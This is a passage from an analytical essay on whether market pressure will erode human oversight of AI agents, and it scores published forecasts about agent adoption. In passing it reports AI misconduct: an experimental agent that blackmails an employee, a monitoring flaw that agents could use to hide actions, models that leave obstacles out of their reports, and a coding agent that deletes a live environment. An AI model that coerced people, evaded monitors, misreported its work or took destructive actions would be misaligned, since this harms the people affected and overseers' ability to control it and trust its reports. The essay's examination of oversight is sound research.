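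Bodkin and colleagues also collect statements from AI companies, where the pressure to remove human review is probably strongest. Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck to AI development if its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, said he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, placed Anthropic at a stage where people manage agents by exception, and said it was pushing towards one where Claude itself starts most agents. These are a few people's descriptions of unusual workplaces, but they come from the companies that design the products other people use.

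### From approving each action to automatic screening

Coding tools changed how they handle approval during 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents auto mode, which uses an automatic classifier, as a safer option than switching off permission checks when users want to start a large task and walk away. The OECD's AI incident monitor classed the March release as a safety improvement in its entry *Anthropic Introduces Claude Code 'Auto Mode' with Safety Guardrails* (2026). OpenAI's rival tool, Codex, has a comparable setting called Auto-review.

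Before changing the default, Anthropic tested how well people review permission requests. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

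The testers had little reason to be careful, because they knew they were in a study and the code wasn't theirs. An engineer working on a live system might do much better than 13.6%. Anthropic was also testing its own product. But the decline within a session is what one would expect if approvals become routine clicks. The artificial setting alone can't easily explain the decline, since the setting was just as artificial at the start.

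Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed in his comment on the announcement that automatic screening is better than constant requests for approval. But he pointed out that it still missed 11% of the harmful actions, and he asked for more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm. Unlike screening, this would also remove the second condition of the blackmail scenario, access to sensitive information.

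Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests. Teams that choose auto mode may already be busier, so the gain from dropping approvals could be much smaller. Even so, managers whose competitors use the same tool are likely to find the figure persuasive.

The move to screening supports only part of the fourth premise. People check less, but a classifier checks each action before it takes effect, and it seems to check dangerous commands better than tired users do. It may not stop an agent like Alex, though. The classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and Anthropic's tests concentrated on damaging commands, data leaks and attempts by outsiders to hijack the agent. A polite email to a colleague that mentions his affair would destroy nothing and might never leave the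 company's network.

### When a check pays for itself

A firm that cares only about money should review an action when the review costs less than the losses it prevents:

$$c < e \times s \times L$$

Here $c$ is the cost of one review, $e$ is the probability that the action is a harmful error, $s$ is the share of such errors that the reviewer catches, and $L$ is the loss from an uncaught error.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one action in 1,000 goes wrong, reviewers catch half of the errors, and each review takes 30 seconds from someone paid $60 an hour, so it costs $0.50. If an error costs $200, a review saves $0.10 on average, which is less than it costs. If an error costs $5,000, a review saves $2.50 on average, five times its cost. Review breaks even when an error costs $1,000.

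The share of errors caught matters as much as the size of the loss. The next table keeps the invented cost and error rate but uses the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment, assuming that people catch errors in general as often as the testers caught dangerous commands.

| Reviewer | Share of errors caught | Loss above which review pays |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive reviewer (invented) | 50% | $1,000 |
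| Average tester | 13.6% | About $3,700 |
| Tester after 50 or more requests | About 5% | About $10,000 |
| Average tester, in addition to the classifier | 0.6% | About $88,000 |

The figure in the last row is so high because the testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. Once a decent automatic check is in place, a person who clicks through requests adds almost nothing, and a firm could remove that person without being reckless. By this calculation, human review is still worthwhile for the few actions with very large potential losses, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

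Review also becomes harder to justify as agents improve. If errors fall from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the attentive reviewer is worth paying for only when an error would cost more than $10,000, so a potential loss of $5,000 no longer justifies review as it did before. This can happen without pressure from rivals. It can also happen without any change in how a model behaves when someone threatens to replace it, because a lower rate of ordinary mistakes is weak evidence of how it would behave then.

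### Losses that drop out of the calculation

Firms have to estimate the probability of harm from experience, which is unreliable for rare events. If a harm occurs once in ten million actions and costs $50 million, a reviewer who catches half of such cases saves $2.50 per review on average, more than the $0.50 the review costs. But about 90% of companies whose agents take a million actions would never see a case. They would find no record of review preventing such a harm, and would probably cut it.

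Limited resources have a similar effect. A company worth only $5 million can lose no more than that, however much damage its agent does. The same review then saves the company $0.25, so it has a financial reason to skip it even if it knows the true probability.

The calculation also leaves out harm to other people unless someone makes the firm pay for it. If a $5,000 error costs the firm $500 and its customers the rest, review at $0.50 no longer saves the firm money, although it would still be worthwhile once the customers' losses are counted. With blackmail, most of the harm falls on the victim, who may have good reasons to hide it from the employer. If the threat works, there may be no complaint or incident log entry, so successful coercion would be underrepresented in the records that firms use to decide how much review they need.

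### Why markets might favour control

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will mostly favour human control. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI, mainly because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. They argue that removing people from slow steps and letting AI do larger tasks end to end makes a system harder to understand and control. They acknowledge that companies will always be tempted to do this, but argue that the risks will keep them from giving up too much control.

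Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars, where they think safety partly determined which companies succeeded. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse results, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. The explanation is convincing for Cruise, but the decisive factor there was that a regulator took away its licence. The case shows that caution can win where the authorities can take a careless company off the road. It is less clear that customers alone would have done the same.

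Narayanan and Kapoor describe races to the bottom on safety as extremely common in history, citing steamboats, mining and meatpacking. They give much the same reason as above, which is that companies could leave others to bear the harm. They contrast self-driving cars with social media, where TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms. Neither the market nor regulators did much about it, because it is hard to prove which harms the algorithms cause. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

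An office agent has features of both. If a blackmail message came to light, its source would be obvious, as in a car crash. Unlike a crash, though, a threat sent by email may stay private. The prediction also depends on agents continuing to make costly errors. It is persuasive for the agents of 2025, which failed often and visibly, but it becomes less so as ordinary errors become rare, because the remaining harms are mostly ones that firms undercount.

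Narayanan and Kapoor also don't defend approval of every action. They think it ends in rubber-stamping or loses to less safe competitors, which comes close to conceding the fourth premise for that kind of review. The controls they expect to replace it include *auditing*, which means assessing a system before and during its use, and *monitoring*, which means watching it in real time so that people can step in when it departs from expected behaviour. They would add circuit breakers that stop a system automatically when it crosses a set limit. Claude Code's auto mode already has something similar. It returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

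Someone who accepts the fourth premise could reply that firms will underinvest in these controls too. The break-even formula also applies to monitoring, which costs less per action than human approval and so will often be worth the expense where approval isn't. But firms deciding whether to monitor will undercount rare and external harms in the same way.

### Companies that put people back

Amazon is the clearest recent example of a company adding human checks, although it disputes much of the story. According to a Financial Times report cited by GeekWire, one system in Amazon's cloud division suffered a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. Engineers had reportedly let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon objected to the claim that its AI tools were to blame. The newsletter Last Week in AWS reports that the proposed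 remedy was mandatory peer review of AI-generated changes to live systems, and adds that Amazon had been laying off thousands of the people needed to do it.

A series of outages then hit Amazon's shopping site in early March 2026. Rogelberg (2026) writes in *‘Proceed with caution’* that during one of them, more than 22,000 users reported problems and customers couldn't check out. The Financial Times reported that an Amazon executive planned to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement. Fortune (2026) adds that, according to the Financial Times, an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting about the outages.

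In its public reply, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that the cause of that one was unrelated to AI. It also said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The agent's role makes the cause hard to call wholly unrelated to AI. But because a person acted on the advice, the incident doesn't show what happens when an agent acts alone.

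Whatever the cause, Amazon reportedly tightened review. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, in which engineers had to obtain two reviews and document each change before deployment. Amazon was promoting AI coding tools heavily at the time and had strong reasons to want speed. The break-even calculation predicts this response when a company bears the loss itself and can see it within minutes. Amazon's response is much weaker evidence of how companies would handle harms that fall on other people or take months to appear.

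Klarna's reversal is better known but less relevant. Sbeglia Nin, in *Gartner: More than 40% of agentic AI projects will fail by 2027*, reports that the Swedish payments company paused hiring for some roles and gave incoming customer service to AI. Its chief executive later told Bloomberg that the AI's work was of "lower quality" than that of human staff, and Klarna resumed hiring for those positions. Companies do retreat from automation, then, when customers notice the difference. But Klarna brought people back to do the work, and nothing in this account suggests that it wanted them to supervise AI or worried about an agent acting against its interests. Sbeglia Nin also reports that Gartner lists rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls among the reasons why firms will cancel agent projects, and a project cancelled for the last of these reasons never gets to run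 without human review.

### Liability, insurance and postponed duties

Legal liability can correct the calculation by making a firm pay for harm to others. In the earlier example, a firm that bore only $500 of a $5,000 loss had no reason to review, but a firm that expected to pay the full amount would have one. Liability might also improve review itself. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. An employee who expects to be held responsible for an agent's email will presumably read it more carefully than Anthropic's testers read their permission requests.

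Insurance could help with rare harms in particular. A company whose agents take a million actions will probably not see a harm that occurs once in ten million actions, but an insurer covering a hundred such companies would expect about ten cases and could charge more to companies that let agents act unchecked. This works only if victims come forward and the insurer knows how each client supervises its agents. If every client pays the same premium, insurance gives them less reason to keep human review, because they no longer bear the losses it would have prevented.

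Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't specify well how much understanding is enough. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, firms covered by those duties have one fewer reason to pay for oversight. The delay may matter little for an agent like Alex, since general office email probably isn't a high-risk use under the Act.

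American banking supervisors have long expected banks to document their models, record problems and fix them. But their revised 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. Bodkin and colleagues take this to mean that even the most mature tradition of managing model risk doesn't yet cover agents. They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, without AI assistance, and halt the work if nobody understands it. They know of no published scheme for frontier AI that requires work to pass such a test before it continues.

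### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has some of the strongest reasons of any company to move fast, but it slowed down several times in 2026 after security incidents involving its agents. In August, it stopped reinforcement-learning training of models intended for release for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security caused significant costs and delays to research, and that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

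A second pause followed in September. OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it considered not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted making the new model less useful to make it safer. The model's stricter limits make it less helpful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity work.

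These decisions count against the simple version of the fourth premise, in which competitive pressure always outweighs caution. OpenAI gave up time, computing power and some sales while competing closely with Anthropic. But the interruptions were short. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the September pause began, and Bloomberg notes that the new model arrived days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI also had reasons for caution that an ordinary company whose agent had caused no visible harm would lack, because its agents had affected outside organisations and the incidents were public knowledge.

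The safeguards OpenAI added were also mostly automatic. Classifiers inspect the models' activity and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which send the likely serious violations to staff. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Infobae reports that by November OpenAI also had a central system, Control Room, that can stop the models' tasks. This resembles the monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. It could interrupt an attack that takes hours, but a single threatening email would reach its target long before the 30 minutes were over.

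Monitoring of this kind can also fail. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier in the year, found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every such weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the repairs. In OpenAI's own tests, both GPT-6.2 models more often left out obstacles they had met when describing their work, which may make it harder to supervise agents by reading their reports.

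## What was predicted about autonomous agents, and what happened

The argument from forecasts is mostly about things that haven't happened yet, so it matters how accurate earlier forecasts of agents were. Since late 2024, consultancies, AI executives, professional forecasters and sceptics have all made predictions about agents, and the dates for some have now passed. Most relate only indirectly to the blackmail dispute, because they were about software budgets or the general pace of AI. The exceptions are METR's trend, which Bengio cited alongside the experiments, and the predictions of Narayanan and Kapoor, who are themselves part of the dispute.

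Scoring a prediction requires a *resolution criterion*, which is the observable fact, date and source that settle whether it came true. A prediction is *borne out* if it met the criterion by that date, *not borne out* if it did not, and *not yet due* if the date is still ahead. Whatever the date, a prediction *cannot be resolved* if reasonable people could disagree about the result because of its wording or a lack of data.

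The consulting firm Deloitte made the earliest of these predictions in November 2024. Two months later, in *Reflections* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote about agents joining the workforce. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. Gartner published three predictions that June and several more about business software in August (Gartner, 2025). Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted slower progress, and the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes his forecast in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* Two more forecasts come from InfoCom's *Η Gartner βλέπει εκρηκτική αύξηση των AI agents στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026) and Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026).

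| Forecaster and date | Prediction | What would settle it | Position by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, report, November 2024 | 25% of companies using generative AI launch agent pilots in 2025 | Share that started a pilot | 38% piloting in Deloitte's 2025 survey | Borne out |
| Deloitte, press release, November 2024 | 25% of such companies deploy agents by 2025 | Share with agents in production | 11% in the same survey | Not borne out |
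| Altman, January 2025 | Agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and change companies' output | No measure given | Large gains at some software firms, little elsewhere | Cannot be resolved |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A set pace of progress during 2025 | The scenario's own figures | About 65% of that pace | Not borne out |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, spring 2025 | AI spreads slowly, over decades, in high-consequence tasks | Methods in use for such tasks | Too early to tell | Not yet due |
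| Narayanan and Kapoor, spring 2025 | AI won't meaningfully beat trained people at geopolitical forecasting or at persuading people against their own interests | No date or margin given | Open | Cannot be resolved |
| Gartner, June 2025 | Companies cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 | Count of projects started and cancelled | No count | Not yet due |
| Gartner, June 2025 | Agents make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028 | Count of all work decisions | No workable measure | Cannot be resolved |
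| Gartner, June 2025 | 33% of enterprise applications include agentic AI by 2028 | Inventory of applications | No count | Not yet due |
| Gartner, August 2025 | Most enterprise applications have AI assistants by the end of 2025 | Inventory of applications | No count | Cannot be resolved |
| Gartner, August 2025 | 40% have task-specific agents by the end of 2026 | Inventory of applications | No count, and two wordings | Cannot be resolved |
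| Karpathy, late 2025 | The "Decade of the Agent" | No measure given | One year in | Not yet due |
| Anthropic, capacity plan | Tenfold growth a year | Revenue and usage | About eightyfold, annualised, in early 2026 | Not borne out (too low) |
| Gartner, via InfoCom, May 2026 | Up to 150,000 agents per large company by 2028 | Count of agents | About 15 in 2025 | Not yet due |
| Business leaders surveyed by Deloitte, August 2026 | Most agents generally autonomous within four years (61% of leaders) | Permissions of agents in use | Too early to tell | Not yet due |

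Only four of the fifteen forecasts have a result, because six are not yet due and five can't be scored. Two of the four are the same forecast in different words, and only one of the four came true.

### Deloitte's pass and fail

In its full report, Deloitte predicted that a quarter of companies using generative AI would launch "pilots or proofs of concept" of agents in 2025, rising to half in 2027. In its press release, Deloitte expected the same quarter to "deploy" agents. A company can run a pilot for a few weeks with a handful of staff and made-up data, so the prediction in the press release was much stronger.

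In Deloitte's 2025 survey, 30% of organisations were exploring agents, 38% were piloting them, 14% had systems ready to deploy and 11% were using them in production. If these groups don't overlap, 63% had at least reached the pilot stage, and the report's forecast was far too low. The press release's forecast was more than twice the 11% using agents in production.

The forecast concerned companies that use generative AI, while the survey figures are for organisations in general. This difference doesn't make the press release correct, because 11% of all organisations would equal 25% of those using generative AI only if 44% were using it. That is hard to believe when 93% were at least exploring agents.

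An agent that counts as deployed in Deloitte's sense might still work under supervision. The 2024 report recommended having a person review decisions after the agent has made them, which it calls "human on the loop". That review would come too late to stop a threatening email.

### Two ways to quote Gartner

Gartner's June 2025 release doesn't discuss Anthropic's full blackmail study, which came out the same month. Sceptics can still cite the release for the projects Gartner expects companies to cancel, and people worried about unsupervised agents can cite it for the decisions Gartner expects agents to make.

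These predictions are compatible. If every firm starts ten agent projects, cancels four, and has one of the remaining six take over all customer complaints, the cancellation rate is 40%, but the firms have still handed over many decisions. Gartner described most projects at the time as early experiments "driven by hype", and their cancellation is weak evidence about how widely the remaining projects will be used.

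A 40% cancellation rate also isn't clearly bad. According to Deloitte's 2024 report, only 30% of generative AI pilots reach full production. If the rest count as cancelled, the cancellation rate for those pilots is 70%, and Gartner's "over 40%" could mean that agent projects succeed unusually often. Gartner doesn't define a project or say when one counts as cancelled.

If cancellation requires a formal decision, the forecast could fail because nobody makes that decision. *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (IT-Online, 2026) reports on Gartner's survey of 2,002 chief information officers and other technology executives between May and July 2026. Gartner put the chance that an AI use case succeeds at one in five, but only 31% of respondents had guidelines for when to stop a pilot from going into production, and 17% had them for abandoning low-value projects that were already live. Many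 poor projects may therefore continue. In the blackmail dispute, a neglected agent that still has its login details could be a greater concern than a cancelled one.

Gartner listed three reasons for the cancellations, and only one, inadequate risk controls, has much to do with safety. The Cyprus Mail report on the release left that reason out. Deloitte changed the claim more, writing that over 40% of projects will "fail" because older computer systems can't support them. A reader of either version would learn nothing about whether companies are likely to withdraw agents they consider dangerous.

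A more recent Gartner prediction does address that. According to Exame's *Agentes de IA chegarão a 40% dos aplicativos corporativos* (2026), Gartner expects that 40% of companies may downgrade or switch off autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance failures discovered after incidents. This would count against the premise that competition steadily weakens control, although the companies would have acted only after something had gone wrong. The prediction isn't due yet, and because Gartner said only "may", it would not be strictly wrong if fewer companies did this.

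### What 15% of decisions would require

The 15% figure is the best-known forecast of how much work agents will do on their own, and it is more demanding than it looks. Not every firm will use agents, so those that do must hand over more than 15% of their decisions. If $s$ is the share of all work decisions made at firms that use agents, the share $d$ that those firms must delegate is

$$d = \frac{0.15}{s}$$

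If 40% of firms contributed and all firms made equally many decisions, each contributing firm would have to delegate 37.5% of its decisions to agents. The 40% is generous, since it is McKinsey's figure for large companies that were scaling agents in at least one function. In the survey behind Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, only 17% of organisations had deployed agents. On the same assumption, each of those organisations would have to delegate 88% of its decisions.

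Large firms have more employees and presumably make more decisions, which lowers the share they would need to delegate. If the 40% of firms with agents made 60% of all decisions, they would need to delegate a quarter of theirs. That is still a lot for companies that mostly use agents in a few departments. It is possible by 2028 if agents spread quickly, but broad adoption alone wouldn't be enough.

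The bigger problem is that nobody knows what to count as a decision. An agent that sorts 500 messages overnight has made 500 decisions if each message counts, or one if the whole job does. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions, the agent made about 30% of the decisions about what to do and about 80% of the decisions about how to do it, so either figure could be cited as its share.

Agents also make decisions that nobody made before. If an office's staff make 1,000 decisions a day and an agent adds 200 small choices about messages people used to ignore, the agent makes 200 of 1,200 decisions, or about 17%. That passes Gartner's threshold, even though the staff still make all the decisions they made before.

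Banks' fraud filters and firms' spam filters were already making enormous numbers of decisions without human approval in 2024, so Gartner's starting point of 0% for that year can be right only if Gartner doesn't count them as agentic AI. The 2028 result will therefore depend partly on which products vendors have relabelled as agents, a practice Gartner criticizes in the same release.

A better measure might follow a random sample of employees and their software for a day. It would list only consequential decisions, such as spending money or writing to someone outside the team, and record whether a person approved each one before it took effect. This would be expensive, but its results would matter to the dispute. Gartner's release describes no measurement, so in 2028 Gartner or another firm will most likely publish an estimate that others can't check.

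(This 15% is separate from the one in Gartner's 2025 survey, which was the share of IT leaders at least considering fully autonomous agents.)

### Counting agents in software

In June 2025, Gartner predicted that 33% of enterprise applications would include agentic AI by 2028. Two months later, it predicted that 40% would have task-specific agents by the end of 2026. The same analyst, Anushree Verma, commented on both releases. If both forecasts measure the same thing and are accurate, the share would have to fall from 40% to 33% by 2028. Gartner may have defined "agentic AI" more strictly than "task-specific agents", or it may have raised its estimate, but the August release doesn't explain the difference.

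That release is also inconsistent. It opens with a flat 40% but later gives the figure as "up to 40%", which would also cover a share of 6%. Gartner weakened its forecast about assistants after publication. A version that IT-Online reproduced predicted assistants in "almost every" application by the end of 2025. Gartner revised the release on 5 September, and the main text now predicts them in "most" applications, though the summary still has "the vast majority".

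Someone could in principle check these forecasts by listing enterprise applications and testing each one. They would have to decide whether a product with hundreds of modules counts as one application, and they couldn't rely on vendors' descriptions. At the end of September 2026, with three months to go, Exame still reported the 40% as a forecast and gave no current share. It also described Gartner's "less than 5%" as an earlier forecast, when Gartner had given it as the actual level in 2025.

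Even a precise count of applications that include agents would be of limited use here, because an application can include an agent that most customers never switch on or one that needs approval at every step.

Gartner's 2026 forecast of the number of agents is closer to the $N$ in the expected number of coercion cases. InfoCom reports that Gartner expects large companies, such as those in the Fortune 500, to go from about 15 agents each in 2025 to as many as 150,000 by 2028. That is a ten-thousandfold increase, which means doubling about every 2.7 months for three years. Exame reports, citing Microsoft, that the number of active agents in Microsoft 365 grew fifteenfold in a year. Three years at that rate would turn 15 agents into about 50,000. Gartner's forecast is steep but not absurd, at least if a small script that summarises documents counts as an agent.

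Gartner doesn't expect these agents to be fully autonomous within two years, and its analyst Max Goss expects people to stay involved for security and governance reasons. But 150,000 agents would outnumber the employees of many of these companies, so people could hardly approve each action. The forecasts of agent numbers and human involvement are consistent only if involvement means something looser, such as setting rules or looking into exceptions.

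### Executives on their own products

Altman's remark is the most quoted prediction about agents, usually without its hedge. He wrote that in 2025 "we may see" the first agents "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". A year later, Newport quoted the sentence accurately but called it bold and concluded that none of it had happened. A prediction that something "may" happen can't strictly be wrong, and Altman didn't specify how many companies or how large a change.

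Without the hedge, the prediction was more accurate for software than Newport allows. Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025, but Newport treats it and OpenAI's Codex as achievements of earlier years that failed to spread to other work in 2025. In late 2024, Deloitte's example of an autonomous software engineer was Devin, which resolved nearly 14% of the issues in a benchmark test and, like its rivals, still made too many errors to work without oversight. Output per developer doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied, which is a material change, though part of the increase came in 2026 and the setup was unusually favourable.

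Outside software, Newport has the stronger argument. He describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying to choose an item from a drop-down menu on a property website. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, had said that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT started "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling in paperwork and booking hotels. OpenAI did release the product, so a generous reader could count Weil's prediction as correct too. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, promised a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. That prediction is too vague to score, and there is little sign of such a revolution in McKinsey's finding that the share of firms attributing any profit to AI hadn't changed.

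Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2026 that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. He was describing his expectation after the event, so there is no criterion for judging it as a forecast. His remark is still some evidence, because the head of a company that sells AI has little obvious reason to understate agents' progress.

Anthropic, by contrast, underestimated its growth. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had planned its capacity for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about eightyfold in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, they roughly tripled during the quarter, while the plan implied growth by a factor of about 1.8. One quarter can't establish a yearly rate, and growth over the full year may well have been closer to the plan.

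A capacity plan is still better evidence of what a company believes than a blog post, because a wrong plan costs money. InfoCom mentions that heavy demand has at times led Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict access to their models, as one would expect if they had planned too cautiously. The growth covers chatbots and coding tools as well as office agents, so it shows how much people use the models but reveals very little about what people allow the models to do.

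### People who forecast for a living

*AI 2027* contains many specific figures, and in early 2026 its authors graded those for 2025. They estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and they considered most of its qualitative predictions on pace. Self-grading is a reason for some caution, but they did report that their best-known work had predicted faster progress than occurred. Few of the other forecasters in the table have published a similar assessment.

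The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, found that its forecasters expected too little. It asks a panel of experts to forecast measures such as METR's 80% horizon, and in 2026 it concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

On the forecasting website Metaculus, the estimated dates for general AI moved later. By July 2026, they were August 2028 for a weak version and October 2032 for a stronger one. The change shows that at least some forecasters thought their earlier dates were too soon, but it isn't an error, since neither date has passed.

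Narayanan and Kapoor argue that questions like these are easy to settle because they are narrow. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute discusses a Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity", which forecasters gave a 95% chance of happening by 2040. The question is decided by performance on exam problems in mathematics, physics and computer science. An AI system could pass those exams and still be unable to do the job of anyone who took them, so they consider the definition too weak to reveal much about AI's effects.

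This is a good criticism, but Gartner's 15% forecast for autonomous decisions at work has the opposite problem. Such decisions are much closer to what people want to know about than exam scores are, but nobody can count them. METR's horizons fall between the two in both relevance and ease of measurement.

### Scoring the sceptics

Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there had been "overpredictions going on in the industry", and that what others called the year of agents was more accurately the "Decade of the Agent". Altman's and Benioff's statements give the first claim some support. The second is a forecast that runs to the mid-2030s. Even then it could be hard to score, because the name would fit both a decade in which agents gradually become reliable and one in which they take over most office work.

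Marcus told Newport that the language models underlying these agents would never be able to do what their makers had promised. Because he said "never", his forecast could be proved wrong but not confirmed. The opposite is true of Altman's forecast, because he said only what "may" happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow diffusion has a milder form of the same weakness. They describe it as their median outcome but give no probabilities, so faster diffusion would count against them, but it would be unclear how wrong they had been. They compare AI with electricity, whose productivity benefits took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central power station. On that timescale, data from 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence for either side. Slow growth in the Census figures is consistent with their view, but also with the early stage of much faster diffusion.

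In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime, insurance risk or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Repeating the count in 2030 would be a decent test of the prediction that AI will spread slowly in high-consequence tasks. If modern models had taken over most of these uses by then, that would be strong evidence against it.

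The test depends on fixing the list of high-consequence tasks in advance. People tend to consider a task high-consequence partly because institutions are cautious about it. If a hospital or bank quickly handed a task to an agent, a defender of slow diffusion could reply that the task was less consequential than it seemed. Few people would list managing an inbox alongside predicting child maltreatment, for example, but email was all the access Alex needed in Anthropic's experiment.

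Their essay also predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These are good subjects to choose, because a superhuman persuader would be a problem whatever permissions it had. But they don't say what margin would count as meaningful, and they give no date. They could also reasonably object that an AI system that raised far more money for charity than professional fundraisers wouldn't disprove the prediction, because donors aren't acting against their own interests.

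Judged by the standard that Altman and Gartner fail, the sceptics haven't been proved right about anything specific. But most bold predictions with short deadlines fail, so someone who expects less will usually look sensible for the first few years.

### Did capability forecasts err low and deployment forecasts err high?

Some forecasters underestimated what AI can do and some overestimated how fast organisations would use it, but the pattern is not consistent. If it were, worried researchers could correctly say that the technology is ahead of schedule, and sceptics could correctly say that adoption is behind the technology. METR's seven-month doubling time was too slow for software tasks, and so, apparently, was the median expert forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Deloitte's press release overestimated deployment, as did Altman's remark if one ignores the hedge.

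But about as many cases don't fit. *AI 2027* was largely about capability, and it forecast faster progress than occurred. Zuckerberg was disappointed by how agents advanced, and his complaint was at least partly about what they can do. On deployment, Deloitte's report underestimated the number of pilots, and Anthropic underestimated demand. In total, two capability forecasts were too high and two were too low, and the same is true of the deployment forecasts.

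The sample couldn't support the pattern even if every case agreed. If errors were equally likely to go either way, three forecasts would all miss in the same direction one time in four:

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

These forecasts aren't independent. The institute's panel was partly forecasting METR's measurements, and two of the deployment cases are the same Deloitte forecast worded differently. Whether a capability forecast was too low or too high can also depend on whether one checks it against METR's tasks or a company's own, as in Naam's comparison with records from OpenAI and Google.

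A different division fits the few cases somewhat better. Forecasts of how many people would try agents or pay for AI were too low, and forecasts of agents doing routine work dependably were too high. That would make sense, since people can sign up for a trial in an afternoon but need years to reorganise a department around an agent. But this pattern was chosen after looking at the results, and two or three more cases could easily contradict it.

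### Who makes these forecasts, and which ones survive

The predictions that people remember are not a fair sample. A forecast that agents would improve moderately and spread to some departments would have been fairly accurate in 2025, but no journalist would have repeated it. Newport's review is also selective, because he looks back at three enthusiastic executives and no cautious ones. Forecasts can also keep circulating without being tested. DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026) reports that Gartner's Japanese branch was still presenting the 40% cancellation figure in August 2026, fourteen months after the original release.

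Forecasts change when they are retold. eWeek's *Deloitte Global’s Predictions Projects 50% Enterprise Adoption Of Generative AI Agents* (2024) reported Deloitte's forecast of a 25% share of companies as a "25 percent increase" in deployment. A 25% increase on a tiny base would add almost nothing, so someone scoring the article would reach a different verdict from someone scoring the report.

Most of the forecasters also gain from a particular answer. Altman was running a company that needed investors and customers. In its August release, Gartner told software executives that they had three to six months to set a strategy for agents or fall behind, and ended by advertising its advice on how to do so. Gartner also profits from warning that many projects will fail, since worried clients need advice as much as ambitious ones. Its business rewards striking forecasts in either direction and gives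 little reward for checking them afterwards, though this doesn't make its numbers wrong. Sceptics also have reputations to protect and readers to keep.

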